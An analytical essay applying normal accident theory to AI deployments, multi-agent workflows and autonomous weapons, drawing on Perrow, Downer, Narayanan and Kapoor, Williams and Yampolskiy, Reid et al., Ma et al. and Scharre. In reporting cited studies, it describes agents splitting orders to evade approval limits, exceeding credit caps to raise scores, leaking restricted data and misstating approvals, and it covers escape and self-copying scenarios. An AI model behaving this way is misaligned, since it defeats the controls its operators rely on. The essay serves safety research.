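Let p be the chance that one deployment has an accident in one month, and let n be the number of deployment-months, so that ten systems running for a year make 120. Each deployment-month passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the months are independent, all n of them pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

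Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 deployments run for a year. Then n is 12,000, and the chance of at least one accident is about 70 percent. Yet each operator faces a risk of only 0.12 percent a year and could reasonably regard its own system as safe. The table shows the results for 1,000 deployments at this rate and two lower ones.

| Chance of an accident per deployment-month | Average accidents per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Time until an even chance of one |
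|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 70% | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 11% | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 1.2% | 58 years |

If p stays the same, the chance of at least one accident approaches certainty as n grows, however small p is. This is true of ladders and swimming pools as well as nuclear plants, so a regulator can't use it to decide which technologies to restrict. That decision depends on how often accidents happen and how much harm each one does. An average of 1.2 accidents a year is a nuisance if each sends a customer the wrong parcel, but intolerable if each cuts off a city's water.

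Engineers can sometimes reduce the harm even when they can't prevent accidents. Perrow describes the DuPont powder works on the Brandywine river in nineteenth-century Delaware, where explosions were frequent. The builders made the walls facing the river flimsy, so that a blast would vent over the water and spare the neighbouring sheds.

The formula rests on two assumptions that may fail for AI. One is that accidents are independent, but products that share an underlying model may fail together. In the extreme case, a single shared flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of causing an accident in all 1,000 deployments at once. The average is still 1.2 accidents a year, but the chance of any accident in a given year drops to 0.12 percent, and when accidents do happen, 1,000 happen together. Years without an accident are then weak evidence of safety.

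The other assumption is that p never changes. If engineers learn enough to halve it every year while the number of deployments stays the same, the average number of accidents over all future years is 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + ... = 2.4. The chance of ever having an accident is then about 91 percent. If p starts at 1 in 100,000 instead, the chance is about 21 percent. Even the mild claim therefore fails if the rate keeps falling fast enough, and Perrow and his critics mainly disagree about whether it can.

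### Whether the rate can keep falling

Downer gives the clearest argument that the accident rate in some systems cannot fall below a certain level. Every complex plant has stuck valves, blown fuses and obscured lights, and engineers rightly treat each of these as trivial. The odds against any particular combination causing a disaster may be billions to one, but a plant with millions of interacting parts has billions of possible combinations, so sooner or later one of them will cause a disaster. Engineers could build a near-perfect valve for ten million dollars and prevent a repeat of Three Mile Island, but they can't do the same for every component.

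There are also too many possible combinations of failures for ordinary methods of analysis to cover. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each part can fail, usually one part at a time. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations six perspectives*, a survey by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, points out that combinations of three or four failures far outnumber single failures. A system with 1,000 parts has about 166 million sets of three parts and 41 billion sets of four.

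Downer adds that engineers learn little from normal accidents. They learn nothing new about valves when one sticks, and the same combination of failures will probably never recur. An investigation may remove one path to disaster but leave all the others, so the accident rate barely falls.

This argument shows that foresight has limits, but not how often accidents will happen despite it. Billions of possible combinations produce an accident within a plant's lifetime only if enough of them are both dangerous and likely, and Downer doesn't estimate how many are dangerous or how likely they are for any plant. He also takes the design as given. Perrow allows that many production processes probably began as complex and tightly coupled, until experience led engineers to simplify them and add slack, and he thinks air traffic control changed in this way. So "cannot be prevented" is best read as a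 claim about the people who run a particular design. Its designers can change it, or society can decide not to build it, which Downer calls the only absolute defence.

Downer then extends inevitability to a kind of accident that Perrow considered avoidable. In April 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of the fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading, and had allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers believed that the tiny cracks around rivets could not grow beyond that length between inspections. In certain conditions, however, a row of them could suddenly join into one long crack.

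A single part had failed from a known cause, so in Perrow's terms this was a component failure accident. Downer argues that nobody could have been expected to prevent it, because the mistaken belief rested on extensive laboratory tests and decades of experience. He calls such cases epistemic accidents. They are more likely in highly innovative systems and tend to recur until someone corrects the belief, but engineers learn a great deal from them.

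Downer doesn't discuss AI, but his category may suit it better than Perrow's. AI developers also have to infer from tests how a new system will behave in use, and some well-supported inferences will turn out to be wrong. If most unavoidable AI accidents are of this kind, they should be most common early on and become rarer as developers learn from them. That pattern depends on the technology changing slowly enough for the lessons to still apply, and frequent new models would bring new mistaken beliefs.

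### Which systems the theory covers

Perrow's prediction is useful only to the extent that people can tell which systems are complex and tightly coupled. Even Downer calls complexity a "diffuse measure". He also classes assembly lines as tightly coupled, because one stoppage halts the whole line, whereas Perrow put most manufacturing on the loose side of his chart. They may have different factories in mind, but neither offers a scale that could settle the disagreement. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, lists imprecise core concepts among the long-standing complaints about safety theories and notes that the main debates have hardly progressed in years.

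SINTEF's attempt to classify two Norwegian accidents illustrates the difficulty. The first was a train collision on a single-track line at Åsta. The coupling was plainly tight, since trains can't swerve, but the interactions were mostly linear, and several people had warned of just such an accident. SINTEF found it hard to argue that this was a system accident.

The other case was a blow-out at a well on the Snorre A oil platform. The planners had considered the well somewhat complex, but not the planned operation. After losing control of the well, the crew had to infer what was happening underground from vague signs, such as the absence of an expected rise in pressure. The complexity was far easier to see afterwards. An analyst who rates a system as complex because it has surprised its operators can't then use that rating to predict surprises. Leveson and colleagues found a similar circularity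 in how Perrow placed some industries on his chart.

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, identify two further obstacles to testing the theory. A system with a long accident-free record could still have a normal accident tomorrow. Also, whether a normal accident took place often depends on where analysts draw the boundary of the system. In the flash crash of 2010, for example, nothing failed within a trading firm whose algorithm paused as designed, but the market as a whole failed.

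An accident-free record cannot refute the claim that an accident will happen eventually, but it can test claims about the accident rate. If 12,000 deployment-months pass without an accident, the chance of an accident in any one deployment-month is probably below 1 in 4,000, because a higher rate would produce that record less than 5 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 accident-free deployment-months, or 25 years for 1,000 deployments. Developers replace their models far more often than every 25 years, so direct evidence for very low accident rates will be scarce whichever theory is right.

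Silvast and Kelman argue that normal accident theory is still worth teaching and using in design because, even if it is a truism, society does not act as though it were true. This is a fair defence of the theory as a warning to engineers, but a warning that is consistent with every outcome can't justify treating AI more strictly than other technologies.

### Hopkins's objection

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts badly and has little relevance to policy. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) examined Perrow's model case and concluded that management failures, especially in communicating information, readily explain the accident. He added that this explanation shifts blame away from the operators just as well as Perrow's does. He later held, in *Issues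 in safety science*, that the theory "fails to explain any real accident".

Perrow's own account of Three Mile Island gives Hopkins some support, since three of the four initial failures had happened before. Downer replies that warnings are recognizable only in hindsight, because before the accident nothing distinguished those faults from the countless other irregularities of a working plant. Deciding between them would require knowing how many plants had the same faults and equally poor communication but no accident, and neither Hopkins nor Downer provides that comparison.

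Downer argues that covering only a small number of cases is not a defect in the theory, because Perrow identified a restricted class of unavoidable accidents and left the rest to other theories. Where analysts disagree about a particular case, Downer treats the normal accident as an ideal type, a pure concept that real events match more or less closely. This defends the concept but makes it less useful for prediction. Downer himself reclassifies one of Perrow's examples, the DC-10 airliner accidents caused by a faulty cargo-door latch, as component failures. If supporters can't agree on which past accidents count, they will struggle to say how many to expect from AI.

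A small class of accidents could still do most of the harm if each one were catastrophic. But the historical evidence for this is weak, because Perrow excluded Bhopal and Chernobyl, two of the deadliest industrial disasters, from the class. His theory gives a reason to worry about rare AI catastrophes that nobody can foresee, but not to expect them to do more harm than ordinary faults that somebody failed to fix.

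Other safety researchers, including the high-reliability school, accept more of Perrow's diagnosis but not his pessimism. In *Beyond Normal Accidents*, Leveson's group credits Perrow with recognizing the real difficulties but calls him "unnecessarily pessimistic" about the chances of dealing with them.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic still in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. By "normal" they mean ordinary, like electricity and the internet, rather than inherently prone to accidents. They think that developers and deployers should have the main responsibility for preventing AI accidents, that market forces will in many cases give them enough reason to do so, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps.

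They do not deny that accidents will happen. They expect the number of deployments (n) to grow slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, while incentives and better engineering push the accident rate (p) down. Both are necessary, because if companies cut the accident rate tenfold but run ten times as many deployments, the yearly chance of an accident stays about the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow adoption partly on a list of about 50 applications, such as criminal risk estimation, that use machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute much of this lag to safety, because complex models are hard to test for every situation.

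One exception was a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which indicated the diagnosis during testing but came too late to help in practice.

The list is good evidence about decisions that institutions make slowly and under scrutiny, but weaker evidence about AI agents, because a software company can connect them to its live servers without asking a hospital board or a regulator. Slow adoption in medicine doesn't limit how often this happens.

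The essay uses self-driving cars to illustrate the power of incentives. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety contributed to these failures. But four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, had drawn lawsuits and scrutiny without clearly succeeding or failing in the market. The example also supports regulation more than market forces, since a regulator took away Cruise's licence.

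Narayanan and Kapoor concede that markets sometimes fail. In meatpacking, steamboats and mining, companies competed by neglecting safety because others bore the cost, and this competition ended when regulators made the companies pay. In mining, by the essay's dates, it lasted through the nineteenth century and into the twentieth. They also think social media shows that when harms are hard to trace to a product, companies face little immediate damage to their reputations and regulators act slowly. Accidents that arise from several interacting systems, the kind Perrow describes, may be hard to trace too, so market incentives should work badly at preventing them.

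Their engineering advice partly agrees with Perrow's. They recommend giving AI systems access only to what a task requires and making actions reversible, which simplifies interactions and adds slack. They also recommend redundancy, but Perrow is much more doubtful about it. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers kept adding backup components to prevent shared failures and that the added complexity was a main source of those failures.

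Narayanan and Kapoor cite the flash crash as an example of successful regulation because it led to new circuit breakers that halt trading. Regulating in response to accidents is reasonable when society can survive and study them, as it did the flash crash. It is much less reassuring for systems whose first serious accident could be irreversible, which are the systems Perrow wanted to restrict in advance.

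The essay also compares AI with nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations because the harm from a nuclear accident falls mainly on the country that allows it. They expect the same restraint with AI, apart from military uses, which they leave out of their analysis. Local harm gives governments a reason for caution, but that reason didn't prevent Three Mile Island, and it applies less well to a model that one company supplies to customers in many countries.

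They name three ways in which their optimism could fail:

- Competition could be unusually intense because AI is so valuable.
- A company could be so large that its failure harms everyone, as when an agent that controls most consumer devices destroys data on all of them.
- An AI agent run by an obscure company could escape its operators' control and copy itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the last case as misalignment, meaning that the AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions, and they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They expect organizations to test a system in less important settings before trusting it with consequential decisions. Such testing should catch a system that behaves badly by itself, but it is less likely to catch a normal accident, because the cause may lie in connections that exist only in the final setting. A coding agent may work on a practice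 copy and still cause trouble on the live system, where other programs depend on the same files.

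## Rating the complexity and coupling of AI applications and groups of agents

Perrow's theory lacks a scale for complexity and coupling. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville tried to supply one for AI. Users rate an AI application before anything goes wrong, then apply a few rules to turn the ratings into precautions.

### From theory to ratings

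The rater first chooses a target, something the AI's output affects. In a chemical plant, the target could be a valve, the flow through it or the reaction downstream, and an analysis of the valve alone might miss the worst outcome. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore advise repeating the ratings for several targets and for different boundaries between the AI and the surrounding system.

Four ratings describe whether people could step in before a fault does harm:

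- Time delay is roughly how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect.
- Observability runs from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for an AI whose relevant workings are trivial to understand.
- Human attention is how many hours a day someone monitors the AI, or how long passes between checks.
- Correctability runs from 0, for a fault that nobody can correct, to 5, for one that is trivial to correct.

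The rater then estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a human adversary has taken control of the AI. Williams and Yampolskiy treat this as an upper limit because most AI failures are accidents. They found some malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports.

To rate coupling, the rater judges how many connections the AI has with other components and how strong they are. To rate complexity, the rater judges how far the interactions depart from simple, predictable ones. The text describes a scale of 1 to 5 for each, but the table that combines them into a system accident risk has only three levels:

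| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Another table combines the energy in the system with the knowledge gap, the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. Each rating gives the amount of damage and the most distant group it could reach: operators (1), users and other staff (2), bystanders (3) or future generations (4). A household appliance that uses familiar technology gets L2, for low damage that reaches its users. A nuclear plant with a large knowledge gap would get C4, for catastrophic damage that reaches future generations.

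Williams and Yampolskiy, unlike Perrow, count connections when they rate coupling and record slack separately, mainly through time delay and correctability. An agent that can only delete files from one disk has few connections, so it could count as loosely coupled even though nobody could stop a deletion in time.

Perrow wrote about plants whose equipment does not pursue goals. For intelligence and human-like qualities, the method adds four scales from 0 to 3:

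- Autonomy runs from a simple if-statement to a system that acts on its own motivation.
- Goal complexity runs from ordinary software, which has no goals, to a system that can hide its goals and try to improve itself.
- Escape potential runs from none to the ability and drive to break through most security measures.
- Anthropomorphization, the tendency to see software as human, runs from a calculator to an AI that people could mistake for a human in unrestricted conversation.

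The rules then link ratings to precautions. If the delay is short and observability or attention is poor, the operator should add monitoring. If correctability is low and the system can't go offline, it needs a backup that doesn't use AI. High possible damage calls for conventional safeguards and human oversight, and significant damage to bystanders or future generations calls for an ethics committee. If the AI rates 2 on any of the four AI scales, the operator should train staff, create an ethics board and, for cybersecurity, treat the AI as a weak human adversary. If it rates 3 or might reach 3, the operator should cut the system off from networks and consult AI safety experts.

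If the system accident risk is medium or higher, the operator should simplify the system around the AI and add centralized control to reduce both complexity and coupling. This rule conflicts with the paper's own summary of Perrow, in which centralization reduces complexity but increases coupling.

### A worked case: Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 for light conversation. Users manipulated it into producing hate speech, and Microsoft took it offline permanently. Williams and Yampolskiy rated Tay as follows, with its posts as the target.

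| Property | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Seconds | Tay wrote and posted replies within seconds |
| Observability | 1 | Microsoft's engineers failed to notice the problem |
| Human attention | Minutes | Staff probably watched constantly but could not read every post |
| Correctability | 2 | Microsoft could shut Tay down at no practical cost |
| Maximum damage | Loss of reputation | Tay could produce hate speech |
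| Coupling | High | Interactions on a social network are highly coupled |
| Complexity | Complex | Social interactions are highly complex |
| System accident risk | Catastrophic | High coupling and complex interactions |
| Energy level | Low | Tay had no physical effects |
| Knowledge gap | Medium | Companies had released few chatbots on this scale |
| Potential damage | L2 | Low energy and a medium knowledge gap |
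| Autonomy | 2 | Tay interacted freely with users and learned speech patterns from them |
| Goal complexity | 1 | It used some form of optimization to choose its words |
| Escape potential | 0 | It could only produce text |
| Anthropomorphization | 2 | Microsoft designed it to sound like a young person |

They concluded that a person should have checked each post before publication and that Microsoft should have consulted an ethics board. The check would have added slack, and they argue it would also have made the interactions more manageable, because social situations are more linear for skilled humans.

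Some of the ratings are questionable. The paper defines correctability as high when the operator can switch the AI off without disrupting anything, which was true of Tay, yet it got a 2. Giving the same target a catastrophic accident risk and low potential damage is also odd. The text describes the accident rating as the risk of an accident and the table's caption as the severity of one, so "catastrophic" could mean either very likely or very bad. Tay's failure also wasn't a normal accident in Perrow's sense, since anyone could follow the path from abusive users to abusive posts.

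### Rating a customer-service agent

The next table applies the method to a simplified version of an agent that Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built to study how AI agents interact inside companies. The agent handles billing complaints and can give each customer one credit of up to $20 without approval. Assume that it serves 10,000 customers, that no other agent can issue credits, and that a manager reads a sample of its conversations every week. The target is the credits it pays.

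| Property | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Seconds | The credit goes out as soon as the agent uses the payment tool |
| Observability | 2 | The company can log every message and payment, but nobody can fully explain why the model chose an amount |
| Human attention | Weekly | Assumed above |
| Correctability | 4 | Staff can switch the agent off and take over, but may not recover credits already paid |
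| Maximum damage | $200,000 | An adversary could pay $20 to every customer |
| Coupling | Low | The agent uses customer records and a payment tool, and nothing else waits for its decision |
| Complexity | Linear | A complaint, a decision and a payment follow in order |
| System accident risk | Low | Low coupling and linear interactions |
| Energy level | Low | The scale puts computers in its lowest class |
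| Knowledge gap | High | Companies use language models widely, although nobody can reliably predict their behaviour |
| Potential damage | M4 | Low energy and a high knowledge gap |
| Autonomy | 2 | The agent pursues a goal through repeated exchanges with customers and tools |
| Goal complexity | 2 | It can form subgoals, and might raise its satisfaction score by paying out needlessly |
| Escape potential | 1 | It may meet its targets in unwanted ways, but it has no tools for breaking into other systems |
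| Anthropomorphization | 3 | Customers could mistake its messages for a person's |

Some of the results are sensible. A lone agent with a $20 limit has a low risk of a system accident, and its short delay and weekly checks are good reasons to add monitoring.

Other results are absurd. M4 means medium damage that reaches future generations, which billing credits can't cause. Lowering the knowledge gap by one step changes the result to L2. The energy scale suits industrial plants, but it would rate the computers behind the 2010 flash crash as low as a vacuum cleaner. The anthropomorphization rating of 3 leads to a recommendation to disconnect the agent from networks, which would stop it from serving customers. Williams and Yampolskiy expected in 2021 that only artificial general intelligence would reach that level, but ordinary chatbots can now meet its definition.

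### What nobody has shown about the ratings

Williams and Yampolskiy do not report testing whether different people would rate the same application alike, or whether high ratings predict accidents. They present three case studies, one of them fictional, and leave rating real systems to future work.

Agreement between raters matters because, in the table that combines coupling and complexity, ten of the twelve possible one-step differences on one scale change the accident risk. Such differences are likely, since the paper calls the distinction between linear and complex interactions "ultimately subjective". For example, a process that seems simple to an experienced operator may confuse a new one.

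Hindsight also affects the ratings. HAL 9000, the fictional computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has an escape potential of 2 given what happens in the story but 0 given what its engineers believed beforehand. An operator would have had to rely on the second rating.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes two relevant kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether an assessment measures what it claims to measure, which is doubtful for a coupling scale that leaves out slack. Criterion validity is whether an assessment agrees with a known standard or real outcomes. The only evidence on criterion validity in Williams and Yampolskiy's 2021 paper is one counterexample. They estimated that an adversary in control of a Roomba robot vacuum could do a few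 hundred dollars of damage, but they acknowledge in a footnote that a similar robot became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

A proper test would have several engineers rate the same deployments independently, and would then compare their ratings with the incidents that followed.

### Why a group of agents needs its own rating

The billing agent's low accident risk depends on the assumption that no other agent pays credits. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They examine groups of language-model agents that a single organization controls, and leave out rival or hostile agents.

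One reason is the number of possible interactions. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten agents have 45. A group of 1,200, roughly the number of agents that exchanged messages around the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, has 719,400.

Designers can rule out most of these possible links. If one central agent assigns all the work and the others never communicate, 1,200 agents have only 1,199 links. But a count of message links can also be too low, because agents that never exchange a message can still affect one another through a shared budget or database.

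Reid and colleagues describe six ways in which such groups fail and suggest how to test for each:

| Failure type | What happens | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent misreads a sales chart as 105,000 units, not 10,500, and others order materials and book trucks for the larger number | Insert the error in a simulation and measure its cost |
| Communication failure | An engineering agent calls a substation "stable", and a public-relations agent announces that power is back | Search message logs for ambiguous terms and vary the wording |
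| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud detectors built on one model all miss the same new scheme | Compare the agents' answers to unfamiliar cases |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt a confident colleague's weak marketing plan | Show agents false answers from peers and count how often they abandon correct ones |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders extra stock while another raises the price and kills demand | Have agents predict one another's actions and check the predictions |
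| Mixed motives | An agent splits orders into $9,999 pieces to avoid another agent's $10,000 approval limit | Give agents contradictory goals in a simulation |

These findings are conceptual and the examples are invented, although Reid and colleagues cite experiments that support some of the mechanisms. Most of the six failure types would raise a group's ratings for complexity or coupling. Cascades and conformity resemble tight coupling, because errors pass unchecked from agent to agent. Communication failures, poor theory of mind and mixed motives make interactions harder to foresee. Monoculture collapse is Perrow's common-mode failure, and can happen even if the agents never interact.

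Reid and colleagues acknowledge that groups can also be safer than single agents. Several agents voting on a decision may correct one agent's mistake, unless they all make the same one.

Because some failures emerge only over time, Reid and colleagues recommend starting with repeated simulations, then moving to an isolated realistic environment, a small pilot and monitored deployment. Testers should compare the group with a single agent doing the same work. If a language model grades the results, they should compare its grades with those of human graders. Reid and colleagues also suggest estimating the failure rate in use by multiplying the rate in simulation by a safety factor. A simulated rate of 2 percent and a factor of 5 would give an estimate of 10 percent, but the choice of factor is a judgement.

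### What Ma and colleagues measured

Ma and colleagues measured failures in groups of agents. They defined thirteen risks, each consisting of a workflow step and a rule that the step must follow, such as a spending limit. They counted a failure only if the record contained evidence that an interaction between agents contributed to breaking the rule. They built simulated workflows for five of the risks and ran each with ten language models, for 1,158 runs in all, including some supplementary ones. They defined the other eight risks but did not simulate them.

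| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents handle one customer's complaints | Credits within each agent's limit together exceed the customer's cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| A reviewer investigates an outage that a powerful vice-president blames on a vendor | The official report gives the wrong cause | 45 of 120 (38%) |
| Agents pass along a request for a discount | An email to the customer misstates whether the company has approved the discount or submitted it for approval | 38 of 150 (25%) |
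| An assistant consults a specialist with access to restricted records | Restricted information reaches an employee who may not see it | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| An agent assigns a contract review based on reviewers' own claims | The work goes to a reviewer without access to the necessary company policies | 149 of 240 (62%) |

The billing agent comes from the complaints workflow. A simulated customer asked five agents for compensation over twelve days without mentioning earlier credits. Each agent could give up to $20. The handbook capped credits at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforced the cap. Checking past credits took six simulated minutes, and the targets for resolving a complaint were six to ten minutes. Larger credits also raised satisfaction scores. Agents broke the cap in 70 percent of runs under mild performance pressure and 87 percent under strong pressure.

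Adding the other four agents raises the billing agent's system accident risk from low to medium, though the agent itself is unchanged. The target is now the customer's total for the quarter. Coupling is medium, because five agents draw on one allowance but there are days between contacts when someone could check. Complexity is moderate, because the effect of each credit depends on what the other agents have paid. This workflow failed in most runs despite its medium rating, so the rating does not estimate how often failures occur.

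The complaints workflow doesn't fully support the claim that safe agents can form an unsafe group. In one run, earlier credits had already reached $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and the next agent read $50 and paid $15. Both stayed within their individual limits, but they broke the written cap even though they had read the running total. All 60 runs used five paying agents, so they don't show whether one agent handling every complaint would have kept to the cap.

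The contract workflow is a better example. The general analyst's stated confidence nearly matched its tested ability, and the legal reviewer honestly estimated that a job due in twelve hours would take several days. The assigning agent reasonably chose a faster reviewer given the information it had, but only the legal reviewer could consult the policies needed to spot the contract's decisive flaw.

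This workflow also provides evidence about slack. When Ma and colleagues relaxed the assigning agent's deadline, misassignments fell from 77 to 20 percent. After a similar change to the discount workflow, misleading emails fell from 9 to 5 in 30 runs, but the agents also sent fewer emails, so the share that were misleading fell only from 43 to 38 percent. Wrong information appeared during a handoff in 96 discount runs, and later steps caught it before it reached the customer in 60 of them.

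No model was safest in all five workflows, which supports rating deployments as well as models. The percentages don't estimate how often company systems fail, because Ma and colleagues designed the workflows to expose these failures. The researchers also knew in advance what could go wrong, so the failures are not normal accidents in Perrow's sense and better fit Leveson's account of missing controls.

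Ma and colleagues then used AI agents to diagnose each failure, change the workflow and review the change. For credits, they recommend a shared running total, a form of the centralized control that Williams and Yampolskiy advise. In 20 new runs of the repaired complaints workflow, no customer's total exceeded the cap. Across all five repaired workflows, the original failure recurred in 3 of 100 runs, though each retest used only one model. A new audit of those runs produced 30 findings of other kinds, including 14 related interaction risks. As Downer argued about accident investigations, fixing one cause of failure can leave others in place.

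## Competition and machine speed in military AI

Military systems face opponents who want them to fail, whereas the agents in Ma and colleagues' experiments all worked for the same company, and Reid and colleagues left hostile agents out of their analysis. Researchers applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, two years before Maas applied it to AI in general.

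The best-known example is Scharre (2016), *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre set aside the legal and ethical objections to autonomous weapons, assumed that they would work properly in most conditions, and asked how much worse their failures would be than those of weapons that wait for a person's approval. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding places much of the blame for military software accidents on how militaries buy and develop software, often years before the accident.

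### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until a person corrects it. He illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical. Suppose all four use the same flawed software, which mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
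| HARM, a homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | Which radar to attack | One wrong target, in a small area |
| Harpy, a munition that can search for over two and a half hours | Which area to search | One wrong target per munition, over a wide area, and operators may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Whether to make each strike | One missile astray before the operator can stop the rest |
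| Drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | Which area to patrol | A wrong target for every missile it carries |

The software is equally bad in all four cases, so the difference in damage comes from how it is deployed. Scharre adds that identical weapons share their flaws, whereas thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had missed. Scharre's worst case is "mass fratricide", in which a whole fleet of weapons attacks its own side.

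A failing weapon could do harm without firing, a point Scharre credits to John Borrie of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. An armed machine that ignores commands would keep its own side out of an area, much like an accidental minefield.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot batteries that Maas cited shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A separate system that identifies friendly aircraft should have caught the error, but it worked badly, as training exercises had already shown. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and approved the launch. An army investigation later criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question".

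The operator's failure wasn't independent, although Scharre counts it as one of three independent failures, along with those of the software and the identification system. Suppose each of the three fails once in 100 encounters. If the failures are independent, all three coincide once in a million encounters. If the operator accepts whatever the software reports, the operator adds no protection, and the accident happens whenever the other two fail together, or once in 10,000 encounters.

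The second shootdown came about a week later and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. After the first accident, crews had kept their batteries on standby. One battery then falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile. Ding attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but the battery was in automatic firing mode and launched at once. Investigators could not establish why the missile hit the F/A-18, though it may have locked on to the nearest aircraft.

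Scharre treats both shootdowns as normal accidents. The second fits Perrow's definition well, because several events combined in a way the crew did not understand. The first fits badly because, as Ding points out, operators and pilots already knew about most of the identification problems. Scharre also reports that the poor identification system was a known fault, and he considers both that fault and the crew's excessive trust preventable.

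The Patriot's failure rate depends on the denominator. Scharre reports two shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18 percent. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements because he includes an F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The army had 60 batteries in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board estimated that they had millions of possible encounters. By that measure, the failure rate was around one in a million. Both rates are accurate, but a developer who quoted only the one-in-a-million rate would make the weapon look much safer than it seemed to pilots.

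Scharre argues that people still made a difference by stopping the batteries after each accident. The conditions behind the Tornado shootdown would probably have recurred, so a fully autonomous Patriot could have gone on destroying friendly aircraft. He compares the person who approves each launch to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because approval adds slack between launches.

UNIDIR is more doubtful about this remedy in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which drew on an expert meeting that both Borrie and Scharre attended. It notes that greater autonomy can increase the supervisor's workload and weaken their grasp of what the machine is doing. A human backup, like other kinds of redundancy, can also make others complacent. Operators may end up as scapegoats for machines they could neither understand nor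 control. Scharre also wants training that keeps operators from approving launches out of habit, so the two positions differ mainly over how much such training can achieve. Stephanie Carvin has also written about "normal autonomous accidents" in these weapons.

### How an opponent removes slack

A shipowner who shortens a tanker's schedule removes slack to save money. In military competition, each side deliberately removes the other's slack and also gives up some of its own to keep pace.

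Speed is the most obvious pressure to automate, because waiting for a person's approval is a disadvantage when the other side's weapons fire without it. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries already have air and missile defences with a mode that fires unless a person intervenes, because a large salvo could overwhelm human operators. If attackers respond with larger and faster salvos, defenders will need that mode more often.

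Opponents also jam communications, which can cut the link a person would use to stop a failing weapon. UNIDIR points out that commanders may cut the link themselves, because radio silence preserves surprise. The weapon then follows rules that people set beforehand. Scharre calls these rules "fail-safe" if they allow attacks only on approved targets, "fail-dangerous" if they also allow self-defence, and "fail-deadly" if they allow attacks on new targets.

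Deception makes accidents more likely and harder to stop. An enemy can send false signals, break into the software, or provoke a predictable response. UNIDIR observes that commanders may therefore not want their weapons to be too predictable. This puts them at odds with safety engineers, who rely on predictable behaviour.

Rivals also keep their software secret, so nobody can test how their systems will interact. CNAS's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) illustrates the problem with a textbook on fly genetics that reached $23.6 million on Amazon in 2011. Two booksellers' programs were each setting a price based on the other's listing, one slightly below it and the other about 27 percent above, so each round raised both prices by roughly a quarter. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but neither seller could see the other's rule.

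Even without an attack, rivalry can make people distrust the information they would normally use to catch an error. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system misidentified sunlight on clouds as five incoming American missiles. Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington, but they would have had little reason to believe a denial. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. It is unknown what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

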